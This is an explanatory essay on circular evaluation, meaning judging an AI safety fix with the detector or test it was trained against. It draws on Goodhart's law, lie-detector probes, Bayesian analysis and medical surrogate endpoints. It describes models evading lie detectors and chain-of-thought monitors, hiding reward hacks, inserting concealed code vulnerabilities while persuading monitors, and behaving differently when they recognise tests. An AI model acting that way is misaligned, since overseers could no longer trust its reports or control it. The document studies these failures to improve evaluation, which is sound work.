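# Circular evaluation: when a safety fix is trained on the metric used to judge it

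## What circular evaluation is

Circular evaluation is an error in judging whether a fix to an AI system worked. A developer uses a measurement to find a fault in the system, trains the system until that measurement improves, and then cites the improvement as evidence that the fault is gone. The fix may well have worked, but because the training targeted the measurement, the measurement was likely to improve either way.

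In a hypothetical case, a company has a chat model and a lie detector, a program that flags answers in which the model seems to be lying. The detector flags 20% of the answers in a large sample. The company trains the model further, penalizing every flagged answer. It then asks the model new questions, and the detector flags 1% of the answers. The company announces that it has cut lying by 95%.

The 1% flag rate means that the penalty succeeded in reducing flags, but not necessarily lying. The model may now lie less, or it may lie as often as before in ways that the detector misses. Either change would have satisfied the penalty, which responds only to flags. Before the training, a low flag rate would have been decent evidence of honesty. Afterwards, its value as evidence depends on which of these changes the training tends to produce, and the flag rate cannot settle that. Testing on fresh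 questions does not help either, because the company is still using the same detector.

### Terms

The *target property* is what the developer wants to know about or change in a system, here whether the model is honest. A *metric* is an observable score used as a sign of the target property, here the flag rate. A *detector* is a metric that flags individual outputs or internal states as showing a fault. A *mitigation* is a change to training intended to reduce a fault. *Training on a metric* means letting the metric, or data chosen to resemble it, shape the updates to the model.

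*Circular evaluation* is citing a better score as evidence that a mitigation works when the mitigation trained the system to improve that score. Training on a metric is not circular evaluation unless the score is also cited as evidence. If the company trains against its detector and then pays fact-checkers to go through 500 answers by hand, that check is not circular. The fact-checkers supply a *held-out measurement*, one that had no influence on the training it is used to judge.

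Whether training on the metric improves the system is a separate question from whether the metric can still show that improvement. The company's model might be far more honest than before, even though the 1% is poor evidence of it.

### Some machine learning

A language model computes its output from billions of adjustable numbers called weights. Fine-tuning on examples means training a working model further on a chosen set of texts, such as honest answers to awkward questions, so that it becomes more likely to produce similar text.

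In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers instead of learning to copy examples. A scoring rule gives each answer a number called the reward (a penalty is a negative reward), and the updates make high-reward answers more likely.

Left alone, reinforcement learning can push a model a long way for a little extra reward, so developers often add a KL penalty, a cost for moving away from the starting model. Cundy and Gleave (2025), in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, ran a real counterpart of the invented case, and one of their training methods maximises

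J(y, x) = R(y, x) − β · D_KL(π(y|x) ‖ π₀(y|x)).

Here R is the reward for answer y to prompt x, π is the model in training and π₀ is the starting model. D_KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average of log(π/π₀) over answers from the model in training, and it is zero when the two models behave identically. The constant β sets how heavily training penalizes this divergence. A large β discourages any behavior that the starting model hardly ever showed, which could be a new style of lying but could also be honesty.

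A probe is a small classifier that takes as input a model's internal activations, the numbers the model computes on the way to an answer. Cundy and Gleave's lie detector is a probe. They fitted a logistic regression to activations from the model's middle layer at the end of each response, using responses they already knew to be truthful or deceptive.

In an automated audit, one AI system tests another. The most relevant audit tool here is Petri, which *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) describes as an open-ended behavioural evaluation that simulates adversarial scenarios to draw out bad behaviour. An auditor model simulates the users and the environment, and a judge model scores the transcripts.

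### Goodhart's law and Campbell's law

The suspicion that measures become less reliable when used for control is usually called Goodhart's law, after Goodhart (1975), *Problems of monetary management*, a paper on British monetary policy. In the early 1970s, central banks began using measures of the money supply to guide policy, and each bank picked the measure that had tracked national income most reliably. By 1975 many of those relationships had broken down, and the breakdown seemed worst for the measures the banks had picked. Goodhart concluded that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once somebody puts pressure on it for purposes of control. In *Goodhart's law* (2018), a first-person account, he called this a "humorous, throwaway line" based on only limited empirical observation.

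The version most people quote, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", is a 1997 rewording by the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern that drops Goodhart's "tend to". In *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) say that people now use the term "Goodhart's law" so widely that its meaning may be ambiguous.

Goodhart's own sentence is about a relationship breaking down. In the invented case, that relationship is the link between flags and lies. He did not claim that the target property gets worse, that every metric fails, or that a failing metric fails completely. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) distinguish a weak law, under which over-optimising the metric is useless for the true goal, from a strong law, under which it is harmful. They prove that which law applies depends on the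 tail of the discrepancy between goal and metric, and that long tails favour the strong law. For a lie detector, this roughly means that a few kinds of answer it misjudges grossly matter more than many it misjudges slightly.

Campbell's law may have come first. Campbell (2011) reprints a paper that the American psychologist Donald Campbell wrote in the 1970s, in which he speaks of laws in the plural. The more a society uses a quantitative indicator to make decisions, the more pressure people will face to corrupt the indicator, and the more the indicator will tend to "distort and corrupt the social processes" it should be tracking. It is useful to separate the claim about the indicator's value as evidence from the claim about the process it measures, because the first can hold without the second.

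Campbell claimed only that his laws held "at least for the U.S. scene" and admitted that his evidence was mostly anecdotal, though the anecdotes are good. In Texarkana, a schools programme paid contractors according to their pupils' gains on an achievement test, and an outside evaluator found that the contractors had taught the answers to items on the final test. They defended themselves by arguing that the agreed goal was, by definition, a higher score on that one test. Campbell still thought achievement tests might be valuable indicators where teachers teach for general competence, but that they lose this value once the scores become the goal.

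Both laws describe people who have something to gain, but the same effect can occur in model training without any such motive. Training reinforces whatever lowers the penalty, so if an undetected lie lowers it as much as the truth does, the penalty gives no advantage to telling the truth.

### How a metric gets into training

The detector affects training most directly when it serves as a reward or penalty. If the company trains on 100,000 answers, the detector gives 100,000 verdicts, which change the model's weights. Cundy and Gleave use their detector less directly. It influences only the labels that mark which of two answers is better, but the model then trains on those labels, so the verdicts still affect the weights.

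A metric can also be used to filter training data. The company would generate many answers from the model, discard those the detector flags, and fine-tune the model on the rest. This involves no penalty, but the remaining answers include both honest ones and lies the detector missed, and the model learns from both.

A developer can even train on a metric without computing it, by writing training prompts that resemble the test. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) describe in *Teaching Claude Why* how Anthropic did this, which they call "training against the eval". They generated tens of thousands of scenarios similar in structure to their test scenarios, in which an AI assistant has a strong goal and an unethical way to reach it. They then used a judge model to keep only the transcripts in which the assistant did not take the unethical option. They think training directly on prompts like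 those in the test is sensible for some narrow faults, such as weakness to one specific jailbreak (a prompt that gets round a model's safeguards), but risky where the test stands for something much broader.

Using the detector only to choose among finished models is much less circular than training on it. Suppose the company trains eight models by different recipes, keeps the detector out of all eight, and releases the one with the fewest flags. The detector has not changed any weights, and a choice among eight carries at most three bits of information (log₂ 8 = 3), far less than 100,000 verdicts can carry. The winner's score will still make it look somewhat better than it is, since the lowest of eight noisy numbers is partly luck.

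The last route is through developers, who read the results and choose the next fix accordingly. It is the hardest to close because reading results is part of a developer's job. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* is a clear example, with AI agents in the developers' role. An agent submits a trained model, a separate evaluator returns scores, and the agent tries again. The paper concludes that the agents cannot overfit a benchmark because they never see the test examples. That seems too strong, since the agents do see scores, and *BAITBENCH* (2026), a study of AI agents that take illegitimate shortcuts, lists repeated queries to the same held-out data as a leak in itself. The paper on automated researchers also reports held-out results that were not used to decide which method won. On those, the top method beat the untrained model on all ten failures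 studied.

This last route does less damage in practice than one might fear, at least in image recognition. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Compass and Certificate* cites work by Recht and colleagues, who in 2019 built new test sets for ImageNet and CIFAR-10, two image collections that researchers had competed on for years. Accuracy fell on the new images, but the models kept nearly the same ranking. This result is only partly reassuring for lie detectors, because their flags measure honesty less directly than correct labels measure how well an image classifier does its job.

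### Neighbouring problems

Statisticians use the terms "circular analysis" and "double dipping" for a related problem, which *Ten common statistical mistakes to watch out for* defines as using the same data first to choose what to test and then to test it. A form of this in AI evaluation affects the "before" number. *Propensity Inference* (Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues, 2026) describes researchers who see no bad behaviour, modify the test scenario until some appears, and then remove one ingredient, such as a threat to the model. The rate of bad behaviour drops, but some drop was likely anyway because of regression to the mean. If the invented company had tried thirty question sets and kept the one with the most flags, its 20% would be too high before any training began.

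Kalaitzidis (2026), in *The Evaluation Trap*, uses "circularity" differently again, for a loop in which benchmarks gradually change what a field means by a capability. In circular evaluation, the meaning of the target property, such as honesty, stays the same.

People most often confuse circular evaluation with test-set contamination, in which test items, or close copies, reach the training data and the model can score well from memory. New questions fix contamination but not circular evaluation, because there the grader itself was used in training. In a borderline case, developers use knowledge about the evaluation tasks during training without touching the test data. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025) call this training on the test task in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*. They do not regard it as malpractice, but they show that it confounds comparisons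 between models. Campbell noted the same grey area in schools, where people were still debating whether contractors could tutor pupils on similar items from other tests.

Circular evaluation differs from self-preference, the tendency of judge models to favour text like their own, which can occur even if nothing was trained on the judge's scores. The two are harder to separate when the judge, or a related model, wrote the training data. *Preference Leakage* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2025) fine-tuned small "student" models on answers from GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 or LLaMA 3.3, then used the same three models to judge the students against each other. Its leakage score measures how far each judge's win rate for its own student exceeds the average of the two judges' rates for that student. For GPT-4o and Gemini, the score averaged 23.6% with one base model and 27.9% with another, while for GPT-4o and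 LLaMA it was about zero (−0.1% and 1.7%). A score near zero doesn't rule out bias, because the score only compares two judges with each other, and two judges with the same bias would also produce it. No judge scored anything during training, but the judges' preferences still reached the students through the examples they wrote.

Reward hacking happens during training, when a model collects reward in a way the developer did not intend, while circular evaluation happens afterwards, when somebody interprets the result. Either can occur without the other. A developer with an independent check can catch a hack, and a 1% result on the training metric is circular even if the model has become perfectly honest. The two are most closely related when the reward includes a monitor for hacking. Cundy and Gleave describe an experiment in which Baker and colleagues penalised a model whenever its written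 reasoning revealed a plan to hack, and found that the reasoning changed so that it no longer triggered the monitor. Citing the drop in flagged reasoning as a success would have been circular, but Baker and colleagues avoided this by evaluating against separate ground truth.

Even a held-out measurement can mislead if a model behaves well because it recognises a test. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, warns that the model's behaviour in evaluation may then not predict its behaviour in deployment. It adds that if the task itself makes the model suspect a test, and the model would meet the same tasks in real use, the suspicion would arise there too, so the test remains reasonably representative.

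*Conditional misalignment* (2026) describes a borderline case. It examines three mitigations for emergent misalignment, the broad misbehaviour that can follow when a developer fine-tunes a model on a narrow set of bad examples. Models that had undergone these mitigations behaved well on standard evaluations but badly in contexts that resembled the original bad data. This could happen even if the models didn't recognise that they were being tested, because the standard questions may lack the features that trigger the misbehaviour.

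## How much a passed test tells you before and after training on it

In a 2025 blog post, Matt MacDermott used probability and an invented example to show how much a passed test should raise confidence in a model. In the example, a developer wants to train an aligned model, meaning one that pursues the goals its developers intended, whereas a misaligned model pursues something else. The developer has a long list of training ideas, but only 10% of them would produce an aligned model. The developer also has a fairly good test, which 90% of aligned models pass, compared with only 10% of misaligned ones.

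Suppose the developer tries 1,000 ideas, which produce 100 aligned models and 900 misaligned ones, and 90 models from each group pass the test. Half of the 180 models that pass are aligned, so a pass raises the chance that a model is aligned from 10% to 50%.

The same calculation is quicker in odds, the chance that something is true divided by the chance that it is false. The base rate, the share of models that are aligned before any test, is 10%, so the starting odds are 10%/90% = 1/9. Aligned models pass 90% of the time and misaligned ones 10%, so the likelihood ratio, the first rate divided by the second, is 9. By Bayes' rule, the odds after a pass are the likelihood ratio times the starting odds, or 9 × 1/9 = 1, which means a 50% chance that the model is aligned.

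With a base rate of 10%, misaligned models are so common that as many of them pass the test as aligned models do, even though the test catches most of them. A model that passes therefore has a 50% chance of being aligned. Many people would expect something nearer 90% from a test this good. That would be correct if half the ideas worked, because the starting odds would then be 1 and the odds after a pass would be 9.

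### Discarding failures or penalising them

The developer can save this test for the end of training, discard any model that fails, and try another idea from the list until a model passes. Alternatively, the developer can change the training objective to penalize failing the test.

Discarding the models that fail gives a 50% chance that the one that finally passes is aligned, which follows mathematically from the set-up. The test did not affect how any of the models turned out, so the one that passes is a random draw from the passing models, and half of those are aligned.

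When the penalty is used in training, MacDermott puts the chance that a passing model is aligned at about 10%. This requires a further assumption, that the test is easy to circumvent, meaning that any misaligned model that fails has almost the same weights as some misaligned model that passes. Gradient descent, the usual procedure for training models, changes the weights in many small steps, each in a direction that lowers the penalty. It therefore turns a misaligned model that fails into the similar misaligned model that passes. Among the 1,000 models, the 810 misaligned ones that would have failed now pass, and so do the 10 aligned ones that would have failed by bad luck. All 1,000 models pass and 100 of them are aligned, so the chance that a passing model is aligned equals the base rate.

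The 10% is a judgement about gradient descent. MacDermott admits that it is not quite a mathematical result, since nobody can be sure how an added penalty changes the path training takes. The developer certainly cannot reuse the 50% for a model trained with the penalty, because the pass rates of 90% and 10% applied to models trained without it. With the penalty, the developer draws from a different population of models, whose pass rates nobody has measured.

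He illustrates the difference with Alice and Bob, who each want to give £1,000,000 to a French speaker. Both use the same test, translating "I want a million pounds" into French. Alice stops passers-by and asks them for the translation, and the first person who manages it does speak French. Bob puts up a poster saying that he is round the corner and will give the money to anyone who can say the phrase in French. The first person to read it gets the translation from ChatGPT and collects the money, so Bob's winner is no more likely to speak French than anyone else on the street.

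Bob's method fails because one phrase is much easier to learn than a language. If he gave a year's notice and required an hour's conversation in person, some of the people who turned up would have learned French to pass. The 10% figure has the same weakness, since it depends on how easily a model can pass without becoming aligned.

Experiments suggest that this varies a good deal. The 2026 essay *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* restates MacDermott's numbers and collects some of the evidence. CoT stands for chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. In one experiment, Anthropic researchers trained Claude Sonnet 3.7 to put hidden vulnerabilities into code without alerting a monitor. When the monitor saw only the finished code, the model used its reasoning to design more sophisticated vulnerabilities. When the monitor could also read the reasoning, the model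 used it to persuade the monitor that the code was harmless. When the researchers trained against both monitors at once, reasoning no longer helped the model succeed without setting off the monitor that read it. Combining the monitors apparently removed the easy way round that each had on its own.

The essay also cites Josh Levy's criticism of Baker and colleagues' experiment, which penalized incriminating reasoning. The monitor checked the model's reasoning but not its actions, so the model could avoid the penalty by changing what it wrote and go on hacking. Levy conjectures that if the monitor had also checked the actions, solving the task properly might have been easier than hiding the hack in both places. This is plausible. MacDermott's 10% seems a sensible default for a test that is easy to game, but too pessimistic for one that isn't.

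Discarding models that fail also has limits. If only 1% of ideas produce an aligned model, and aligned models are twice as likely to pass as misaligned ones, the odds that a model is aligned after a pass are 2 × 1/99, or a 2% chance. Passing seven such tests would multiply the original odds by 2⁷ = 128 and raise the chance to 56%, but only if the tests err independently. A model that gets past one lie detector may well get past the next for the same reason.

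### Both factors depend on the training

In a reply to MacDermott, dil-leik-og, a user of the online forum LessWrong, wrote Bayes' rule with the training method made explicit:

o(A | T, training) = [P(T | A, training) / P(T | ¬A, training)] × o(A | training).

Here A means that the model is aligned, ¬A that it is misaligned, and T that it passes the test. P is a probability, o is odds, and the vertical bar means "given". The fraction is the likelihood ratio and the last term is the base-rate odds. The equation holds however the model is trained, whether or not training uses the test. Discarding failures gives odds of 9 × 1/9. The penalty, on MacDermott's assumptions, gives odds of 1 × 1/9, which is a probability of 10%. That 10% therefore assumes both that the penalty lowers the likelihood ratio from 9 to 1 and that it leaves the base rate unchanged.

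The likelihood ratio may end up at 1, below 1, or well above 1. At 1, aligned and misaligned models pass equally often, so the test is useless but harmless. Below 1, misaligned models pass more often, and a developer who discards failures does worse than one who keeps the first model trained. A test that rewards a model for confessing few mistakes could have this effect, because a mostly aligned model with some small faults has mistakes to confess, while a misaligned model can pass by never admitting any. Well above 1, the test is still worth running. The ratio might even rise if the developer removes from training whatever would help a model get around the test, though more runs would then fail.

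dil-leik-og also disputes that closeness in weights is enough to ruin a test. Suppose the penalty for failing is worth 1 unit of the training objective. If the rest of the objective already favours the misaligned models that fail over their passing neighbours by 10 units, a penalty of 1 unit will hardly move them. If it favours the passing neighbours by 10 units, most misaligned models would have passed without any penalty. The penalty does its damage when the rest of the objective is almost indifferent between the two. For a lie detector that reads activations, near-indifference seems the likeliest case, since little else in the objective depends on how a lie looks to a probe.

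### When training on the test wins

Training on the test can work better than saving it for the end if training raises the base rate of aligned models enough. Suppose the penalty makes the test worthless but also teaches some models to be aligned, raising the base rate from 10% to 60%. Every model then passes, and 60% of them are aligned, compared with 50% of the models that remain if the test is saved for the end and those that fail are discarded. If the base rate rises only to 30%, discarding is better. The table also includes a case in which the test keeps some of its value, with 90% of aligned models and 30% of misaligned ones passing.

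| Use of the test | Base rate | Likelihood ratio | Aligned among models that pass | Average runs per pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saved for the end | 10% | 9 | 50% | 5.6 |
| Trained on, no gain in alignment | 10% | 1 | 10% | 1 |
| Trained on, some gain | 30% | 1 | 30% | 1 |
| Trained on, some gain, test partly intact | 30% | 3 | 56% | 2.1 |
| Trained on, large gain | 60% | 1 | 60% | 1 |

To break even, training on the test has to multiply the base-rate odds by as much as it divides the likelihood ratio. If training reduces the ratio from 9 to 1, it has to multiply the odds by 9, which would raise a base rate of 10% to 50%. If 40% of a developer's ideas already worked, discarding those that fail the test would raise the share to 86%, and training would have to match that. With a base rate of 1%, discarding gives only 8%, which training might beat quite easily.

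MacDermott concludes that training against a misalignment detector is hopeless, but his scenario does not support so strong a conclusion. The arithmetic here does not rule out such training, though whether developers should do it is a disputed policy question that also involves other considerations.

dil-leik-og suggests that timing could explain how training on a test might raise the base rate so much. A weak model may be unable to fake a test that a stronger one would fake easily, much as some ways of teaching values work on children but fail on adults. A penalty applied early might therefore change what the model values, and those values might persist as it becomes more capable. In the paper's thought experiment, the test is just the question "are you aligned?". The developer asks it of weak models and discards those that say no. The developer then trains the survivor on a curriculum that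 makes it easy for honest models to grow more capable and hard for dishonest ones, and penalises wrong answers to the question along the way. By the end, almost any model would say yes, so the final answer is worthless as evidence, but the model may well be aligned, mostly because of the imagined curriculum.

The developer who reaches 60% cannot learn this from the test, which the model passes whether the base rate is 10%, 30% or 60%.

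### A pass and a failure carry different weight

Failing a test can still be informative after a developer has trained on it. Suppose that after training, only 0.1% of aligned models and 2% of misaligned ones fail. An aligned model is then 99.9%/98%, or about 1.02, times as likely to pass as a misaligned one, so a pass raises a 50% chance of alignment to only 50.5%. A misaligned model is 2%/0.1% = 20 times as likely to fail as an aligned one, so a failure multiplies the odds of misalignment by 20, which raises a 50% chance of misalignment to 95%. Even a developer who was 90% sure that the model was aligned should, after one failure, put the chance of misalignment at 69%.

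The two results differ so much because a pass is strong evidence of alignment only if misaligned models seldom pass, and here 98% of them do. A failure is strong evidence of misalignment as long as aligned models fail far less often than misaligned ones, even if misaligned ones rarely fail. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* likewise says that after training on a test, one mostly does not expect it to catch misalignment even when the model is misaligned.

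But failures this informative are rare. If half the models are misaligned, about one model in a hundred fails. The factor of 20 is also sensitive to how often aligned models fail. If noise in the test makes 1% of them fail, the factor drops to 2.

A model that has learned to lie in a way the detector misses will probably pass a repeated test every time for the same reason, in which case the passes after the first add no evidence. If the passes were independent, a hundred of them would multiply the odds of alignment by about 6.8 (1.0194 to the hundredth power).

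A developer should therefore keep running a test after training on it, taking any failure seriously but giving almost no weight to a pass. Training the model against that failure and then retesting would lose the information from the failure, because the new pass would provide as little evidence as the earlier ones.

### The same factors in a real safety case

Developers already argue in roughly this form, though mostly without numbers. Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report*, published in February 2026, argues that Claude Opus 4.6 is very unlikely to have dangerous goals that it pursues consistently across situations. It argues that models trained by the company's current methods are "relatively unlikely" to have such goals, which is a claim about the base rate. It reports that an alignment assessment found no evidence of them, which is the pass. It then argues that the model is very unlikely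 to be able to hide such goals from the assessment. This supports the likelihood ratio, because a pass is informative only if a misaligned model would probably have failed. Anthropic does not consider any of the three sufficient alone.

Two months later, Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) made a similar case for a more capable model, Claude Mythos Preview, but both factors had become harder to defend. The company gave less weight to its experience with earlier models because the jump in capability was larger than between previous releases. On SHADE-Arena, which tests whether a model can complete a secret side task unnoticed, the success rate in transcripts with long reasoning had risen from about 0% to about 3.8%. That rate is still low, and recent models, including Mythos Preview, could not reliably keep a password secret through a long conversation. Anthropic also says that it does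 not directly train on its alignment audits. The argument depends on this, because a misaligned model trained on the audits could pass them without being good at secrecy.

The base rate and the likelihood ratio are less independent in this argument than they look. Anthropic is optimistic about the base rate largely because earlier models showed no warning signs, which is reassuring only if those models could not hide their goals. If the company overrates its ability to catch a misaligned model, it will probably be too optimistic about both factors.

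### If the training ideas fail together

MacDermott's 50% calculation also treats each idea on the list as having an independent 10% chance of working. But dil-leik-og points out that the ideas come from one community, often from the same people, and that successive runs may differ only in a few settings. If alignment is hard, most of the ideas will probably fail together.

Suppose it is equally likely that alignment is tractable, in which case 20% of ideas work, or hard, in which case none do. The base rate is still 10% on average. In the tractable case, a random idea gives a model that passes with probability

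0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.26,

and one that fails with probability 0.74. In the hard case every model is misaligned, so the chance of a pass is 0.10 and of a failure 0.90.

If the first model passes, the probability that it is aligned is the same as in the original example. The chance of drawing an aligned model that passes is ½ × 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.09, and the chance of drawing any model that passes is ½ × 0.26 + ½ × 0.10 = 0.18, so the probability is 0.09/0.18 = 50%.

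Now suppose that ten models fail and the eleventh passes. Ten failures in a row have a probability of 0.74¹⁰ ≈ 0.049 if alignment is tractable and 0.90¹⁰ ≈ 0.349 if it is hard. The two cases started out equally likely, so the chance that alignment is tractable is now

0.049 / (0.049 + 0.349) ≈ 12%.

The base rate for the eleventh idea is 20% of that, or about 2.5%, which is odds of about 0.025. The pass multiplies those odds by 9, giving about 0.23, so the chance that the model is aligned is about 19%. The likelihood ratio is the same as on the first try, but the base rate has fallen because the failures were evidence that the whole list is bad.

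This also changes the overall figure for discarding. A developer who keeps discarding models until one passes will eventually get a pass, even if alignment is hard, in which case the passing model is certain to be misaligned. If alignment is tractable, the passing model is aligned 0.18/0.26 = 69% of the time. Averaged over the two cases, the strategy produces an aligned model about 35% of the time, well below 50%, so training on the test would be better if it did so more often than that. The developer could bring the figure back towards 50% by setting a maximum number of attempts in advance, but might then end up with no model.

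The test is still useful in the tractable case, where it raises the chance of alignment from 20% to 69%. It cannot help in the hard case because there is nothing to find. dil-leik-og thinks a developer with a good test and many attempts should use the failures to identify and drop bad ideas, instead of drawing blindly from the list. That seems right, although the test then influences which training the developer chooses, and there are statistical limits on how often anyone can reuse a test this way.

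### The price of discarding

MacDermott's strategy also assumes that the developer can afford to throw away models that fail. In the original example, 18% of models pass, so getting one pass takes 5.6 training runs on average. At $10 billion a run, the figure dil-leik-og uses for illustration, a model with an even chance of being aligned would cost about $56 billion.

The developer could save money by testing earlier, while the model is still small or half trained, or by returning to a saved intermediate version after a failure. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* notes that the chance of success on the next try then depends on how far back the developer goes and how much the developer learned about the cause of the failure. Runs that share most of their training are more likely to share faults, so the cheapest retries tend to be the least independent.

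If a company can afford only one run, whether it should train on the test depends on what it would do with a model that fails. In the original example, 82% of runs fail, and a failed model has a 1.2% chance of being aligned (10 of 820). A company that would deploy a failed model anyway gains nothing from the test and ends up with an aligned model 10% of the time. It should train on the test if that raises the base rate to 30%, even though discarding failed models was the better choice at that base rate when runs were unlimited. A company that would shelve a failed model deploys a misaligned one only 9% of the time. If it trains on the test instead, every model passes and is deployed, so it deploys a misaligned model 70% of the time at a base rate of 30%, and 40% of the time at a base rate of 60%.

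## What can lie behind a better score

The company in the invented case trained its chat model against a lie detector, and the share of flagged answers fell from 20% to 1%. At least five changes could produce that drop, and several can happen at once.

The model may simply lie less on all kinds of questions, which is real repair.

In narrow suppression, the model stops lying on questions like those the company trained it on but still lies elsewhere. For example, if the training questions were all short factual ones, the model may answer those truthfully but still claim, as a coding agent, to have run tests it never ran. Anthropic's blackmail tests, which a later section covers, raise the same worry.

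Displacement means that the cause of the lying now produces a different fault, which nobody measured. Suppose the model lied because earlier training rewarded answers that users liked. The penalty discourages false statements, but users still like to hear that their business plan is promising, so the model may flatter them more or leave out bad news. The next section describes a real example, reward bias substitution.

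In evasion, the model keeps lying, but in a form the detector does not flag. A model trained against Cundy and Gleave's probe, which reads activations only at the end of each response, might learn to lie early in the response and end with something true. Their experiments produced evasion under some training settings and honesty under others.

The last possibility is that training has made the detector less reliable. The model tells the same lies in the same words, but the signal that the detector relied on has moved or vanished. Developers fit a probe to the activations of one version of a model, and further training changes those activations. The detector can degrade this way even if the training never involved it, for instance if the company only fine-tuned the model on legal documents.

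A model can get a better score without intending to deceive. Only some forms of evasion require that intent, such as when a model works out that a detector is checking its answers and words them to avoid being flagged.

### Telling the explanations apart

Fact-checkers could check the model's answers by hand, both on questions like those in training and on very different tasks. The company could look for other faults, such as flattery, if it also measured them before the training. It could also instruct the trained model to repeat lies that the detector used to catch, and see whether the detector still flags them. The five explanations, in their pure forms, predict different results for these checks.

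| Explanation | Lies on familiar questions | Lies on other tasks | Other faults | Old detector on old lies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real repair | Fewer | Fewer | No worse | Flags them |
| Narrow suppression | Fewer | As many | No worse | Flags them |
| Displacement | Fewer | Fewer | Worse | Flags them |
| Evasion | As many | As many | No worse | Flags them |
| Damage to the instrument | As many | As many | No worse | Misses them |

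If the detector misses the old lies, the company can fit a new probe to the trained model. If the new probe finds the lies, that suggests the signal moved. If it misses them too, that suggests the signal vanished, or at least that a simple classifier can no longer find it.

The check on old lies is imperfect, because a probe may respond differently to lies the model is instructed to tell than to lies it tells unprompted. Searching for other faults is the hardest check to complete, because the company can only find faults it thinks to look for.

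In practice, results will usually be mixed. If fact-checkers find lies in 20% of answers before the training and 8% afterwards, the company has cut lying by 60%, a real success but well short of the 95% it announced. Evasion or damage would probably explain the rest of the drop in flags.

### When a better score means a better system

A better score implies a better system if the training changed the score only by changing the target property. For the lie detector, the causal chain would be:

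penalty → fewer lies → fewer flags

A second path breaks the inference:

penalty → lies that the detector misses → fewer flags

Evasion and damage are both examples of the second path. Narrow suppression is similar. The penalty reduces lies only on familiar questions, but that is enough to reduce the flags.

In the terms of the previous section, the first path raises the base rate and the second lowers the likelihood ratio.

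Displacement can satisfy the condition even when the system is no better for its users. If the model lies less but flatters more, the flags fell for the right reason, and the company can truthfully say that lying is down. So the condition only helps if the developer defines the target property broadly enough to include the faults that might replace the first one.

Sometimes the score alone is evidence of the second path. Suppose the company knew before training that its detector wrongly flags 3% of truthful answers. A perfectly honest model would then have a flag rate of about 3%, so honesty alone cannot explain a rate of 1%. Some of the drop must come from a change in how the detector responds to the model's answers, perhaps because the model now words its true answers differently too.

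### Prentice's criterion

Medical researchers have a precise version of this condition. A clinical trial that counts deaths or illnesses can take years and need thousands of patients, so researchers often use a quicker measure, such as tumour size or blood pressure. They call this a surrogate endpoint, and they call the outcome it stands in for the true endpoint.

The biostatistician Ross Prentice (1989), in *Surrogate Endpoints in Clinical Trials*, proposed that a measurement deserves the name only if a test for a treatment effect on the surrogate is also a valid test for an effect on the true endpoint. To make this checkable, he required that

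λ_T(t; S(t), x) = λ_T(t; S(t)).

Here λ_T is the rate at which the true endpoint, such as death, occurs at time t, S(t) is the history of the surrogate up to then, and x is the treatment. Once a doctor knows the patient's surrogate history, also knowing the treatment should not change the expected death rate. Prentice also required the surrogate to be related to the death rate, since otherwise any irrelevant measurement could qualify.

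The equation fails if a treatment affects the true endpoint by a route that bypasses the surrogate. A cancer drug might shrink tumours but be toxic enough to kill patients. Two patients whose tumours shrank equally would then have different chances of survival, depending on whether they took the drug.

Prentice stressed that a surrogate is valid only for particular treatments. Smoking histories might be a good surrogate for lung cancer in a trial of anti-smoking education, but they would be useless in a trial of a drug meant to prevent lung cancer in smokers. Similarly, a lie detector might measure a mitigation's effect well if the mitigation never involved the detector, but poorly if the mitigation trained against it.

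For the lie detector, the equation requires two models with the same flag rate to be equally likely to be honest, whether or not the company trained them against the detector. This is stricter than the causal condition above. In the previous section's example, a model that passed had a 50% chance of being aligned. If training raised the base rate of alignment from 10% to 60% and the test stayed as accurate, a model that passed would have a 93% chance. The equation would fail because the same score would go with different chances of alignment, but this failure would be harmless because the trained model would be more likely to be aligned.

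This happens because medical surrogates usually come before the outcome, as when lower blood pressure prevents a heart attack, whereas a flag is a symptom of a lie the model has already told. Prentice's verbal definition fits a symptom better than his equation does, because it requires only that flags change when honesty changes.

Molenberghs and colleagues (2002) note that the criteria are not straightforward to verify. This is partly because verification means showing that a difference is zero, and a small study can easily miss a difference that exists. Verification also requires data on the true endpoint, which the surrogate was supposed to make unnecessary. Molenberghs and colleagues also note that Prentice's equation matches his definition only for endpoints with two possible values. A model's overall honesty has more than two, even though a single answer may be classed as either a lie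 or not.

Another difficulty is that the definition covers whether a treatment has an effect, but not how large the effect is. Prentice chose this deliberately because a qualitative link is easier to apply, but patients and regulators want to know how much benefit to expect. Berger (2004) therefore asks in *Does the Prentice criterion validate surrogate endpoints?* to what extent an improvement in the surrogate implies one in the true endpoint.

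Prentice was "somewhat pessimistic" about the idea. He cited a large trial in which the treated group differed from the control group in blood pressure, smoking and cholesterol, yet the expected difference in deaths from heart disease did not appear.

### The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial

The best-known failure of a surrogate concerns drugs for irregular heartbeats. After a heart attack, many patients have extra beats that start in the lower chambers of the heart, and doctors knew that patients with many of them were more likely to die. Several drugs suppressed the beats, and the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) tested whether suppressing them would prevent sudden deaths.

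According to the design summary in Veeva's *Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST)*, 27 clinical centres began assigning patients at random in June 1987. Every patient first tried the drugs openly, and only those who responded went on to the main trial, where they received either a drug or a placebo and neither they nor their doctors knew which. This design favoured the surrogate because it excluded patients in whom the drugs failed to suppress the extra beats.

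The organisers stopped two of the drugs, encainide and flecainide, in April 1989 because too many patients were dying. NEJM Journal Watch (1991) reports that after an average of ten months, 63 of the 755 patients on the drugs had died (8.3%), against 26 of the 743 on placebo (3.5%). Arrhythmia killed 43 of the patients on the drugs and 16 of those on placebo, so the drugs increased deaths from the kind of problem they were supposed to prevent. Another 17 patients on the drugs and 5 on placebo died of other heart conditions.

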